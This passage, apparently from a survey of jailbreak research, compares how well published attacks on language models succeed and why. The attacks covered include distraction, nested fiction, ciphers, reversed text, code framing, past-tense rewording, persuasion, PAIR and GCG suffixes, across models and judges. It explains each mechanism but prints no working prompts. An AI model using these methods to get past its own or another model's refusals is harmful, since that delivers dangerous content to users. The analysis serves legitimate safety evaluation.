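Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Distract Large Language Models for Automatic Jailbreak Attack*, found a similar drop for GPTFuzzer. They reran it from its 77 human-written seeds and tested the most successful template for each target model on 50 harmful requests. The success rates were 87.3% on GPT-3.5-0613 (the June version), 42.7% on GPT-3.5-1106 (the November version) and 24.0% on LLaMA-2. Even with the best template for each model, GPTFuzzer did less than half as well on the November version as on the June version.

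Xiao and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because people wrote most of the seeds for GPT-3.5-0613, so the search starts from texts that suit that model. They did not test this. Liu and colleagues finished collecting their 78 templates in April 2023, before the June version (0613) existed, so if GPTFuzzer's seeds are about as old, people wrote them for earlier versions. It is still plausible that the seeds suit the GPT-3.5 of early 2023 in general, because Shen and colleagues found the March and June versions almost equally vulnerable.

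Alternatively, OpenAI may have protected the November version against known templates, and GPTFuzzer's variants may have been similar enough to the originals to be affected. Shen and colleagues' test with harmless questions supports this explanation for GPT-3.5. It applies less obviously to LLaMA-2, which Meta developed, although Meta may have trained the model on similar texts.

Whichever explanation is right, the weakness seems to be specific to the templates. Xiao and colleagues' distraction attack, which does not start from these seeds, succeeded about equally often on the two GPT-3.5 versions (66.7% and 64.0%) and reached 70.0% on LLaMA-2, so it is unlikely that the November version and LLaMA-2 were simply harder to attack by any method.

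The LLaMA-2 result also conflicts with the rate of more than 90% that Yu and colleagues reported for Llama 2. Part of the gap may be due to the judges. Xiao and colleagues' judge saw both the request and the response, whereas Yu and colleagues' judge saw only the response, so it could count harmful-sounding text as a success even if it did not answer the request. The test requests may also have differed. GPTFuzzer's strength as a baseline therefore depends on who ran it and how, as well as on the target model.

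### Measurements from 2026

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 known jailbreaks on 15 open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. The test set has 1,239 harmful requests, some phrased as technical questions. Without a jailbreak, the models gave harmful answers to about 44% of the requests. The best single jailbreak raised the average to 73%.

The 70 include some attacks that aren't templates, such as encodings, but at least one of the three most successful appears to be an old public template. Its name is among the most distinctive words of a community that Shen and colleagues traced back to March 2023. If the text is the same, some templates still worked on models released a year or two later, probably because not every developer trains against them.

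Individual models can differ widely from these averages. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the jailbreaks that did best overall succeeded only about 6% of the time. Shukla and colleagues also tested a bandit algorithm, which tries different options and gradually favors those that work. It learned from the model's answers which of the 70 jailbreaks to use, and reached a 49% success rate on the same model. So gpt-oss-20b was vulnerable to some known jailbreaks, but much less so to the ones that worked best elsewhere. A researcher who picks a baseline for its reputation could wrongly conclude that such a model resists older attacks in general.

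Commercial models are harder to assess. Shukla and colleagues ran only a small trial on xAI's Grok, using the choices that one of their algorithms had learned on Llama 3.1 8B, and reached a 21% success rate. They also found that success rates on commercial models varied considerably with the settings and the time of day.

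## What do distraction attacks rely on?

Distraction attacks rely on a model failing to refuse a harmful request when the request is only a small part of an unrelated task. The idea comes from research on arithmetic rather than safety.

### Irrelevant text and arithmetic

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school arithmetic problems. They created 58,052 altered problems by varying the topic, names and numbers in that sentence, and tested models on a random sample of 4,000.

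In one problem, a woman pays $8 for a bar of soap that lasts two months and wants enough for a year. She needs six bars, so the answer is $48. After the researchers added a sentence about how often her neighbor buys shampoo, three ways of prompting the model gave $96, $960 and $192.

OpenAI's code-davinci-002, reasoning step by step, solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of those altered by an added sentence. For only 6 of the 100 problems did it solve every altered version that the researchers tried.

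Accuracy was lower when the irrelevant sentence was on the same topic as the problem (63.1%) than when it was on a different topic (80.7%). This fits distraction attacks poorly, because they surround the request with unrelated text. Shi and colleagues recovered part of the lost accuracy by telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information, which raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, and by taking the most common of 20 answers, which raised it to 88.1%.

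The effect also depends on the task and the model. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) tested factual questions and found that irrelevant text only slightly lowered a model's score for the correct answer, and did not lower it for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Related text sometimes helped.

### From wrong sums to missed refusals

To refuse a request, a model also has to pick out the part of the input that matters. If an irrelevant sentence can make a model get an arithmetic problem wrong, a long irrelevant task might keep it from recognizing that one line asks for something harmful. Xiao and colleagues cite Shi and colleagues' arithmetic result as the inspiration for their attack, but the connection is only an analogy because that study did not measure refusals.

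The analogy also leaves out that distraction has to impair the model's ability to refuse more than its ability to answer. The attacker needs the model to miss the harm but still answer the request, and a model that became worse at everything would do neither reliably. In the bookshop, an assistant drawing up a stock list might overlook that one line asks how a novel ends, but it might then just list the novel with its price.

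Distraction attacks could also succeed without distracting the model. If safety training rarely includes harmful requests inside long unrelated tasks, the model may not have learned to refuse them there, which is a case of mismatched generalization. Developers could then fix the problem by adding such examples to the training data. If the attacks instead work because models generally struggle with irrelevant text, models should become harder to attack as they get better at ignoring it. Success rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

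### How the best-known distraction attack works

Xiao and colleagues' attack has three parts. The first, concealment, places the harmful request as a minor task inside a complex, unrelated one.

When the request was only hidden, the model often blended it into the surrounding scenario in its answer. The second part of the attack is therefore an instruction to drop the main task and answer only the minor one. It also requires the model to begin with a set affirmative phrase, a technique called prefix injection. Xiao and colleagues expect this to work because language models tend to give too much weight to nearby text, including what they have just written.

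The third part is an automated search. An auxiliary model writes a template with a slot for the request, the target model answers a set of harmful requests placed in that slot, and a judge scores the answers. The auxiliary model receives the score and writes another template. It is never given the harmful requests, so the template works with any request. As with GPTFuzzer, the search is adaptive but the finished template is static.

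Xiao and colleagues forbade role-play in their search instructions because others had already shown that it works, and they wanted to study something different. This makes their attack more informative about distraction than most, since many templates also contain a persona.

### How well it worked

The table gives the success rate of the best template for each model. Xiao and colleagues used 50 requests from AdvBench for their main results and later tried the same templates on the other 470.

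| Target model | Plain request (50) | Best template (50) | Same template (other 470) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0% | 70.0% | 59.4% |
| GPT-3.5-0613 | 0% | 66.7% | 60.3% |
| GPT-3.5-1106 | 0% | 64.0% | not reported |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 38.0% | 46.8% |

The last column is the fairer test because it covers requests the search did not use. The search tried 50 templates with a budget of 2,500 queries, so it scored each template on 50 requests, apparently the same 50 as in the main results. Success on the other requests was somewhat lower for two models and higher for GPT-4, so the templates were not just fitted to those 50.

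The search contributed less than you might infer from the table, at least on LLaMA-2. The auxiliary model started from two example templates, and the better one already succeeded 66% of the time on LLaMA-2. On GPT-3.5-0613 the better example succeeded 38% of the time, so the search improved the attack much more there.

The measured success rate also depended heavily on the judge. When Xiao and colleagues used GPTFuzzer's judge both to guide the search and to score the results, the success rate on GPT-3.5-0613 appeared to be 91.3%. It was 22.6% when they scored the same templates with their own judge, which also checks whether the response addresses the request. Overstated success rates may be an especially serious problem for distraction attacks, because a model can write a long, sinister-sounding response about the surrounding scenario without answering the request.

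Simple instructions to the target model reduced the attack's success rate. LLaMA-2's official safety instruction cut it from 70.0% to 28.7%. A reminder to answer responsibly, placed around the user's message, lowered it to 24.7% on LLaMA-2, 20.7% on GPT-3.5-0613 and 6.0% on GPT-4, even though the researchers reran the search against the defended models. This resembles the arithmetic result, where an instruction also restored some of the lost accuracy. But a safety reminder might help against any kind of jailbreak, so these results don't show that the attack worked by distracting the model.

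### What happens without the distraction?

The best evidence on the cause comes from an ablation experiment. To see how much each component contributes, Xiao and colleagues removed either the guidance on concealment or the instruction to drop the main task, then ran the search again. The table shows the success rate of the best template. The rate in brackets is for the best five templates, and counts a request as a success if any of the five worked.

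| Version of the attack | LLaMA-2 | GPT-3.5-0613 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 34% (60%) | 34% (44%) |
| Without concealment | 2% (4%) | 34% (40%) |
| Without the instruction to drop the main task | 36% (50%) | 8% (12%) |

The complete attack starts at 34% here rather than about 70% because the researchers gave the auxiliary model no example templates, which would have shown it both components. They used GPT-4 to write the templates because other models could not produce usable ones without examples.

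On LLaMA-2, the attack depended on concealment. Removing it cut the best template's successes from 17 requests out of 50 to one. On GPT-3.5, the best template succeeded on 17 requests with or without concealment. Removing the instruction to drop the main task cut successes on GPT-3.5 from 17 to 4 but barely changed the number on LLaMA-2.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that an attack needs both components to work well across models, which is fair if the goal is a single method for every model. But distraction was mainly responsible for the attack's success on only one of the two models, and this result matters more for understanding what the attack relies on. The 66.7% success rate on GPT-3.5 is therefore weak evidence that distraction works on that model.

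It is less clear what made the attack work on GPT-3.5. Prefix injection may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because the version without the instruction to drop the main task still told the model to begin with an affirmative phrase and succeeded on only four requests.

The successes without concealment may also have involved other tactics. The auxiliary model no longer had guidance on hiding the request, but it could still have written a surrounding task, and an instruction to drop the main task makes little sense without one. Xiao and colleagues list the ban on role-play in the same guideline as concealment, so the ban may have been removed too, and some of these templates may have used a persona. Other readers cannot easily check this, because Xiao and colleagues share their full search prompts only with authorized researchers.

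The low success rate on GPT-3.5 without the second component also has two possible explanations, which the rate alone can't distinguish. The model may have refused, or it may have answered but blended the request into the scenario, which the judge would count as a failure too. In the second case, the instruction to drop the main task makes the answers usable but does little to prevent refusals.

The ablation is also small. Xiao and colleagues warn that a single search can give unreliable results, and they report no spread for these figures. The falls from 17 successes to 1 and from 17 to 4 are probably too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 34% and 36% is only one request. Both models date from 2023, and the two components may affect newer models differently.

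### Harmless topics in a conversation

In Unit 42's *Deceptive Delight*, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks tested a multi-turn version of the idea. The attacker mixes an unsafe topic with harmless ones in a single narrative and then asks the model to expand on it over the next turns. The researchers wrote 40 unsafe topics, built five test cases for each, and ran every case five times on eight models, whose names they withheld:

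$$40 \times 5 \times 5 \times 8 = 8{,}000$$

The attack succeeded 64.6% of the time on average within three turns, compared with 5.8% when the researchers asked about the unsafe topics directly. A language model scored each response from 0 to 5 for harmfulness and for quality (relevance and detail), and an attack counted as successful only if both scores were at least 3. The researchers turned off the content filters, so these rates apply to the models alone, not to the services built on them.

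Unit 42 attributes the result to a limited "attention span" that makes models overlook the unsafe part of a complex text. Two of its findings fit this explanation poorly. Adding more harmless topics did not necessarily improve the results, although it should distract the model more. The success rate was also usually highest in the third turn, when the attacker draws the model's attention to the unsafe topic by asking specifically about it.

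The third turn may work because the model has already written something about the topic and continues in the same direction. The comparison with direct requests can't show whether this is the reason, because the attack adds both harmless topics and extra turns. A conversation with the same number of turns but no harmless topics would have separated the two effects.

### One request among several questions

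An attacker can also hide a harmful request among several harmless ones in a single message. *SequentialBreak* (Saiem, Shanto and colleagues, 2025) tested three formats: a list of questions, an unfinished dialogue and a game with several levels. It tried two templates for each format with 100 harmful requests on six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. The judges saw only the model's answer to the harmful request, to keep the harmless material from affecting their verdicts.

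The list of questions succeeded between 80% and 100% of the time, depending on the model, template and judge. The other formats often did equally well, but sometimes did much worse. On Llama 3, one dialogue template succeeded 99% of the time and the other 35%, according to the same judge. On Vicuna, one game template succeeded 100% of the time and the other 34%.

Both dialogue templates hide the request in the same general way, so hiding it can't explain a gap of 64 percentage points. Other features of the templates must matter, and some resemble persona attacks. Saiem and colleagues' example of the question list includes a fictional character, and in the game format the model is asked to act as the player. Without testing a version that lacks these elements, it is unclear how much distraction contributes to the high success rates.

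Saiem and colleagues argue that the harmless questions divert the model's attention from the harmful one. They leave studying the model's internal workings to future research, so this remains a hypothesis.

### Does long reasoning weaken refusals?

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. This might protect them from distraction by giving them more opportunity to detect a harmful request. But the reasoning also adds text between the request and the answer, and if most of that text concerns something harmless, it could also distract them.

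In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found evidence for the second possibility. They first varied how long the open model s1-32B reasoned about 100 harmful requests. It complied with 27% of the requests when they cut its reasoning short, 51% when it reasoned as usual, and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason longer.

One distraction attack makes a model reason at length about something harmless before answering a harmful request. According to an automated judge, it succeeded on 94% to 100% of 100 requests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, Grok 3 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4. The attack is adaptive and changes how the request is presented, so these rates reflect more than the length of the reasoning.

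In the open model Qwen3-14B, Zhao and colleagues kept the prompt the same and cut off the harmless reasoning at different lengths. As the reasoning grew longer, an internal signal associated with refusal weakened for harmful requests and barely changed for harmless ones. This test isolates the effect of length better than the attack does, but it measures a signal rather than actual refusals.

Other studies found that longer reasoning alone does little harm. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) gave open models reasoning budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens and sent them plain harmful requests. Refusal rates hardly changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of the requests at every budget. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that more reasoning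 made o1-preview and o1-mini more resistant to many attacks, with important exceptions. Wu and colleagues note that the OpenAI study found little benefit for harmful requests, among other tasks.

These results are compatible if the content of the reasoning matters more than its length. Wu and colleagues' models had only the harmful request to reason about, whereas Zhao and colleagues' attack fills the reasoning with an unrelated task. The test on s1-32B is harder to reconcile because it had no unrelated task. However, the researchers lengthened the reasoning in that test by changing the prompt, and the new wording may have encouraged the model to comply.

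The reasoning effort setting, which lets users influence how long the model reasons, also had no clear effect. When Zhao and colleagues tested their attack on GPT-5-mini with 50 requests, it succeeded on 36 (72%) at minimal effort, 38 (76%) at low and 34 (68%) at high. These differences could easily be due to chance.

Researchers also disagree about when during the reasoning a refusal fails. Zhao and colleagues describe a gradual weakening. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* and found that in those trained to imitate a larger model, the first sentence of the reasoning could fully determine whether the model refused. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) instead locates the failure at the end, in the fixed text that closes the reasoning. The point of failure may differ between models. If so, the same distraction would not affect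 all of them equally.

Recent work on long inputs suggests that surrounding text does not always hide a harmful request. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both scored 100% on safety when the long input stated the harmful goal explicitly, but they were less reliable when they had to infer the goal from scattered fragments. The extra safety training also increased refusals of harmless requests, from 1.6% in the original model to 41.2% and 36.4% in the two safety-trained versions.

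## Which other attacks serve as baselines?

Comparison tables in jailbreak papers often include attacks outside the persona, template and distraction families. Eight of these recur, all from 2023 or 2024. Their original success rates are hard to compare because some studies allowed one attempt per request and others allowed hundreds.

### Nested fiction

The DeepInception attack prompts the model to write a story whose characters invent their own stories, and puts the harmful request inside the fiction. *DeepInception* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses the same template for every request, so the attack needs only one message and no auxiliary model.

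Their headline figures, 41.6% on GPT-4 and 42.8% on Llama-2, are based on harmfulness scores, not attack success rates. A judge scored each response from 1 to 5, and the percentage appears to be the average score divided by 5. An attack that the model always refused would then get 20%, which is exactly what several weak attacks got in the same table. On this reading, 41.6% is an average score of about 2.1 out of 5. Liu, He and colleagues (2024) counted successes instead when they compared 16 attacks on eight models in *FlipAttack*. DeepInception succeeded 27.3% of the time on GPT-4 and never on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

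The score also depended on the test set. On GPT-3.5, it was 55.6% for AdvBench requests but 22.2% for a second set, barely above the score that refusals alone would give.

Li and colleagues took inspiration from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which most participants gave what seemed to be dangerous electric shocks because an authority told them to. Competing objectives are a more ordinary explanation, since the model has learned to follow instructions to write stories. But the score tended to rise with the number of nested layers, and the researchers think that nesting keeps the model focused on the surface of the task, which sounds more like a distraction attack. Extra layers make the text both more fictional and more complicated, so the result doesn't show which of the two matters.

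### Ciphers, reversed text and code

Three of the attacks change the form of the request, much as Wei and colleagues did with Base64. Mismatched generalization fits this group best.

CipherChat encodes the request and usually gets an encoded answer back. In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) also told the model to act as a cipher expert, explained the cipher and gave three examples of unsafe answers. With one attempt per request, the most successful English encoding, which replaces letters with standard numeric codes, had an average success rate of 72.1% on GPT-4 and 23.7% on GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's rate was lower partly because it often couldn't converse in code. When people checked 50 responses from each model, 48% of GPT-3.5's were natural and relevant to the request, compared with all of GPT-4's.

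However, one of the study's results fits this explanation poorly. A variant called SelfCipher keeps the role and the three examples but leaves everything in plain language. On requests about crime, it got unsafe answers from GPT-4 70.9% of the time, slightly more than the numeric encoding (68.3%). Without the role, the examples got unsafe answers only 1.0% of the time. Yuan and colleagues suggest that SelfCipher activates a "secret cipher" inside the model. It seems more likely that the role and the examples together make instruction-following conflict with safety, which would be a case of competing objectives.

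The version of CipherChat in later papers' comparison tables may not contain a cipher. Liu and colleagues' FlipAttack comparison used one such version, SelfCipher, which succeeded 41.7% of the time on GPT-4 and never on the other seven models.

FlipAttack reverses the words or characters of a request and asks the model, in a single query, to restore the text and act on it. Liu and colleagues report an average success rate of 78.97%, ranging from 27.5% on Llama 3.1 405B to 94.0% on GPT-4 Turbo. The attack also got past five separate screening models 98% of the time on average.

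The simplest version of FlipAttack succeeded 98.1% of the time on GPT-4 Turbo but only 30.6% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which often failed to restore the text. Mismatched generalization predicts this pattern. On GPT-4o mini, telling the model to work step by step could reduce success to almost nothing. Liu and colleagues think the extra steps helped the model detect that the request was harmful. If so, its refusal training still worked once it had restored the request.

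CodeAttack turns the request into a program for the model to complete. *CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao et al., 2024) tested it on eight models, with one attempt at each of the 520 AdvBench requests. The best of three encodings succeeded 78% of the time on average, but only 54% of the time on Llama-2 7B. The paper's claim that the attack gets past the safeguards of all eight models more than 80% of the time is roughly true only if you take the best encoding for each model.

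The average success rate rose from 51% to 68% to 78% as the encoding became less like ordinary language, which again supports mismatched generalization. The smaller models were an exception, and sometimes misread the task in the least natural encoding. Ren and colleagues also hypothesize that training on code biases models towards completing a program even when the result is unsafe. That would be a conflict between objectives, and both causes could contribute to the same attack.

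### The past tense

A much smaller change to the prompt can also get past a model's refusals. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword harmful requests as questions about the past.

On GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 1% for direct requests to 57% with a single rewording. It reached 88% with 20 rewordings per request, where a request counted as a success if any rewording worked. The 88% is based on a GPT-4 judge, and the equivalent figure with a Llama-3 70B judge was 65%.

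Andriushchenko and Flammarion interpret this as a failure of refusal training to generalize, and they tested whether more training would fix it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on requests that it had not seen in training:

| Share of refusals in the training mix | Past-tense attack success | Refusals of harmless borderline requests |
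|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |

The model could evidently learn to refuse past-tense requests, though this made it somewhat less helpful. The gap in its training data was therefore at least part of the problem.

Still, the past tense is common in pretraining data and ordinary conversation, unlike a cipher. The future tense was less effective, succeeding 61% of the time on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 53% for the past tense on Claude. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models may treat questions about history as more benign than questions about hypothetical future events. They saw some direct signs of this in OpenAI's o1 reasoning models. In successful attacks, the model recognized in its reasoning summary that the request might be harmful, but often answered anyway because the question was historical. It misjudged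 how much the historical framing reduced the possible harm, which neither of Wei and colleagues' two causes describes very well.

### Persuasion

PAP (persuasive adversarial prompts) rewrites a request to persuade the model to answer it. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) drew 40 persuasion techniques from social science and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite requests using them.

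They report a success rate of at least 92% on Llama-2 7B Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "in 10 trials". One trial means going through all 40 techniques until one works, so the attack could send up to

$$10 \times 40 = 400$$

prompts for each of the 50 test requests. With three trials, or up to 120 prompts, the rates were 68% on Llama-2, 86% on GPT-3.5 and 88% on GPT-4. The judge was strict, at least, since only the highest harmfulness score counted as a success.

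Papers that use PAP as a baseline often give it far fewer tries than the original paper did. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) used the five most effective techniques with one prompt each, for a total of five prompts per request. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) used only one technique. Limiting the tries is a reasonable way to save money, but a low score for PAP in such a comparison doesn't contradict the original 92%.

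Persuasion usually counts as a case of competing objectives. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, for example, puts claims of an educational or research purpose in that category because they strengthen the model's tendency to be helpful. The fit is loose, because a persuasive request gives reasons to answer rather than an instruction that conflicts with refusing. Persuasion might also work through mismatched generalization, if safety training contains too few harmful requests that come with good arguments.

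Neither cause explains why PAP failed completely on both Claude models in the three-trial comparison. Zeng and colleagues speculate that Anthropic's use of AI feedback in training caused this failure, but they did not test this.

### Rewriting by an auxiliary model

PAIR's auxiliary model revises the request after each failure, using the target's answer and a judge's score. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) ran 30 parallel searches of up to three attempts each, a limit of 90 queries per request. In the July 2024 revision, PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 requests with Vicuna, 73% with Gemini Pro and 48% with GPT-4, but on at most 4% with Llama-2 and two Claude models.

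The "twenty queries" in the title can give a misleading idea of the cost. On GPT-4, successful attacks took 23.7 queries on average, but this leaves out the requests for which PAIR used all 90 queries and failed. Including those, the average cost per request was about

$$0.48 \times 23.7 + 0.52 \times 90 \approx 58$$

queries, or roughly 121 for every request that succeeded. That is still very cheap compared with attacks that use gradients.

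The judge also makes the success rates uncertain. In a check on 100 responses, it missed 47% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7% of the other responses. Missed jailbreaks make PAIR look weaker than it is. But PAIR stops as soon as the judge reports a success, so over dozens of attempts even a low rate of false alarms can add many false successes. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026), which sorts responses into finer categories, classified PAIR's results mainly as "Rejective".

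PAIR does not fit neatly under either cause of failure, because it is a search method and can use any weakness that the auxiliary model finds. Chao and colleagues gave the auxiliary model three alternative sets of instructions, two based on persuasion and one on role-play. PAIR therefore overlaps with PAP and persona attacks, much as GPTFuzzer overlaps with DAN.

### Suffixes found with gradients

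GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) adds a string of text, usually meaningless to a human reader, to the end of the request. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, searched for strings that make the model likely to begin with an affirmative phrase. The search tries to minimize the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{affirmative opening} \mid \text{request} + \text{suffix})$$

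If the model has a 1% chance of producing the opening, the loss is about 4.6. If the suffix raises that chance to 50%, the loss falls to about 0.7. At each step, the search uses gradients to find promising changes to the suffix, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. This requires access to the model's weights. With 500 steps and 512 candidates per step, a search takes about 256,000 evaluations, the figure Chao and colleagues give for GCG per request.

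The search can also produce one suffix for many requests. The researchers optimized a suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 new ones, using the same model for both steps. It succeeded on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2 7B Chat.

Attacks on closed models have to reuse suffixes found on open ones. Zou and colleagues tried several suffixes on each of 388 requests and counted a success if any of them worked. The success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. (These figures come from the paper's results table; its text gives slightly higher ones for the GPT models.) On GPT-4, plain requests succeeded 8.0% of the time, and asking for an affirmative opening without a suffix raised this only to 13.1%.

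Later studies found GCG much weaker as a baseline. Its success rate averaged 7.4% in Liu and colleagues' FlipAttack comparison, which mostly tested closed models. Results on closed models are weak evidence of how strong GCG is when the attacker has the model's weights. But Chao and colleagues measured a success rate of only 2% on Llama-2 7B Chat even when GCG had access to the weights, though they used a different judge and different requests.

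Both causes of failure seem to apply to GCG. It has the same goal as prefix injection, which exploits competing objectives, and its suffix looks unlike anything in ordinary safety data. Neither cause explains why a suffix optimized on one model often works on another. Zou and colleagues suggest that their suffixes worked better on GPT models because Vicuna, one of the models they optimized on, was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

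### The older attacks compared

The table includes the persona, template and distraction families. Query counts are the per-request limits in the original studies. A "fixed method" changes every request by the same rule, although the resulting text differs from request to request.

| Attack | What it adds or changes | Is the text fixed? | Auxiliary model or weights needed? | Queries per request |
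|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | A character for the model to play | Often | Sometimes an auxiliary model, to write the persona | 1 per attempt |
| Prompt template | A ready-made text around the request | Yes | Neither, except in automated searches | 1 per attempt |
| Distraction (Xiao and colleagues) | An unrelated main task | Yes, after the search | Auxiliary model, for the search | 1, after a search of up to 2,500 |
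| DeepInception | Stories within a story | Yes | Neither | 1 |
| CipherChat | An encoding, a role and examples | Fixed method | Neither | 1 |
| FlipAttack | Reversed text and a task to restore it | Fixed method | Neither | 1 |
| CodeAttack | A program to complete | Fixed method | Neither | 1 per encoding |
| Past tense | The tense of the request | No | Auxiliary model | Up to 20 |
| PAP | Persuasive arguments | No | Auxiliary model | Up to 400 |
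| PAIR | A new version after each failure | No | Auxiliary model | Up to 90 |
| GCG | A suffix | Only if reused | Weights of the target or another open model | About 256,000 evaluations for a new suffix, 1 per reused suffix |

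## How well do the earlier attacks work on recent models?

On models from 2025, several older attacks still get harmful answers about half the time on average, but success rates vary greatly between models. The main evidence comes from *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, which introduces a detail-based attack and, for comparison, tests eight older attacks on 11 models, including GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

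### Eight older attacks on 11 models

Each attack used the same 100 harmful requests, from a test set called MaliciousInstruct, with one message per request. Six of the attacks appeared in earlier sections: CodeAttack, CipherChat, DeepInception, FlipAttack, the past tense and a developer-mode prompt. The other two are simple forms of scenario framing, in which the attacker claims to need the answer either for training a company's security staff or for a novel.

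Of the three main families, the test directly covers only prompt templates. Its eight attacks include no distraction attack and no persona attack of the kind Shah and colleagues studied.

GPT-4 judged each attack from the response alone and counted anything that someone could plausibly misuse as a success, so a success here is not necessarily a useful answer to the original request. The results also don't include plain requests, so it is hard to tell how much each attack added.

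Two of the attacks may differ from the versions in other papers. AutoDAN had generated the developer-mode prompt, and the researchers used it unchanged on every model instead of running AutoDAN's search. The paper's appendix prints the same prompt where FlipAttack's template should be. This could be a copying mistake, but if the researchers used that prompt, they did not test FlipAttack as Liu and colleagues designed it.

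### A filter that judges the requester's motive

The researchers also measured how many attack requests would get past a filter, a second copy of the target model told to judge why someone might be sending the request. They warned the filter that the request might be a jailbreak but did not describe any particular attack.

The filter scored each request from 0 (definitely harmful) to 4 (definitely harmless) and blocked those below 2, so it let through requests scored 2 ("uncertain"). At this threshold it let through 93.05% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in the XSTest test set and 1.54% of the plain requests in MaliciousInstruct. A threshold of 3 would have lowered these rates to 86.57% and 1.18%.

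With the filter in place, an attack has to get past the filter and also get a harmful answer:

$$\text{ASR}_f = \frac{\text{requests that pass the filter and succeed}}{\text{all requests}}$$

On GPT-4o, for example, 87 of the 100 past-tense requests passed the filter and 61 got a harmful answer. Only 54 did both, so the success rate with the filter was 54%.

The table gives averages over the 11 models.

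| Attack | Success rate | Filter pass rate | Success rate with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | 61.27% | 2.09% | 1.73% |
| Past tense | 56.55% | 75.09% | 42.78% |
| Scenario: novel writing | 54.11% | 49.64% | 34.64% |
| DeepInception | 52.36% | 3.45% | 1.91% |
| CipherChat | 49.36% | 15.55% | 10.23% |
| FlipAttack | 48.18% | 1.64% | 0.91% |
| Scenario: safety training | 16.07% | 52.55% | 9.47% |
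| Developer mode | 10.00% | 0.18% | 0.09% |

The filter stopped about 97% of CodeAttack's successes but only about a quarter of the past-tense attack's. The filter and the target were the same model, so a model can evidently detect an attack that would otherwise succeed against it. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 89 of the 100 CodeAttack requests but blocked 97 of the 100 when its task was to judge the motive behind them.

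### Differences between models

The table below shows the success rates of five of the attacks, without the filter, on seven of the models.

| Model | CodeAttack | DeepInception | Developer mode | Past tense | Novel writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 68% | 0% | 61% | 26% |
| o3 | 2% | 8% | 0% | 61% | 1% |
| o4-mini | 3% | 8% | 0% | 62% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 51% | 5% | 1% | 45% | 26% |
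| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 75% | 7% | 73% | 74% |
| Qwen3 | 62% | 36% | 9% | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87% | 100% | 9% | 35% | 88% |

CodeAttack's success rate averaged 61% but ranged from 2% to 100%, so the average describes hardly any of these models well. The developer-mode average is misleading because most of it comes from one model. The prompt succeeded 72% of the time on GLM-4.5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and averaged only 3.8% on the other ten. A researcher who tested it only on OpenAI's models would conclude that the attack no longer works.

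On OpenAI's reasoning model o3, the past-tense attack succeeded 61% to 71% of the time across the three test sets, which include AdvBench and the JailbreakBench set, while each of the other seven attacks succeeded at most 9% of the time on any set.

This attack succeeds at least as often on o3 and o4-mini as on GPT-4o, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed in 2024 that a little extra training could stop it on an older model. Some responses counted as successes may be harmless, because a judge that sees only the response could flag an ordinary historical account.

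GPT-5 came out after o3 but was more vulnerable to some of the attacks. CodeAttack succeeded on GPT-5 between 41% and 51% of the time, depending on the test set, compared with 2% to 8% on o3. The novel-writing scenario also succeeded much more often on GPT-5 than on o3 on all three test sets.

An attack's success rate can depend as much on the set of requests as on the model. CipherChat never succeeded on o4-mini with MaliciousInstruct but succeeded 49% of the time with JailbreakBench. The developer-mode prompt succeeded on Step-2, another Chinese model, 8% of the time with MaliciousInstruct, 18% with AdvBench and 75% with JailbreakBench. CodeAttack has the highest average success rate on MaliciousInstruct, but the past-tense attack has the highest on JailbreakBench (58.82%, compared with 43.64% for CodeAttack) and AdvBench (67.81%, compared with 38.76%).

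### Conspicuous and ordinary-looking requests

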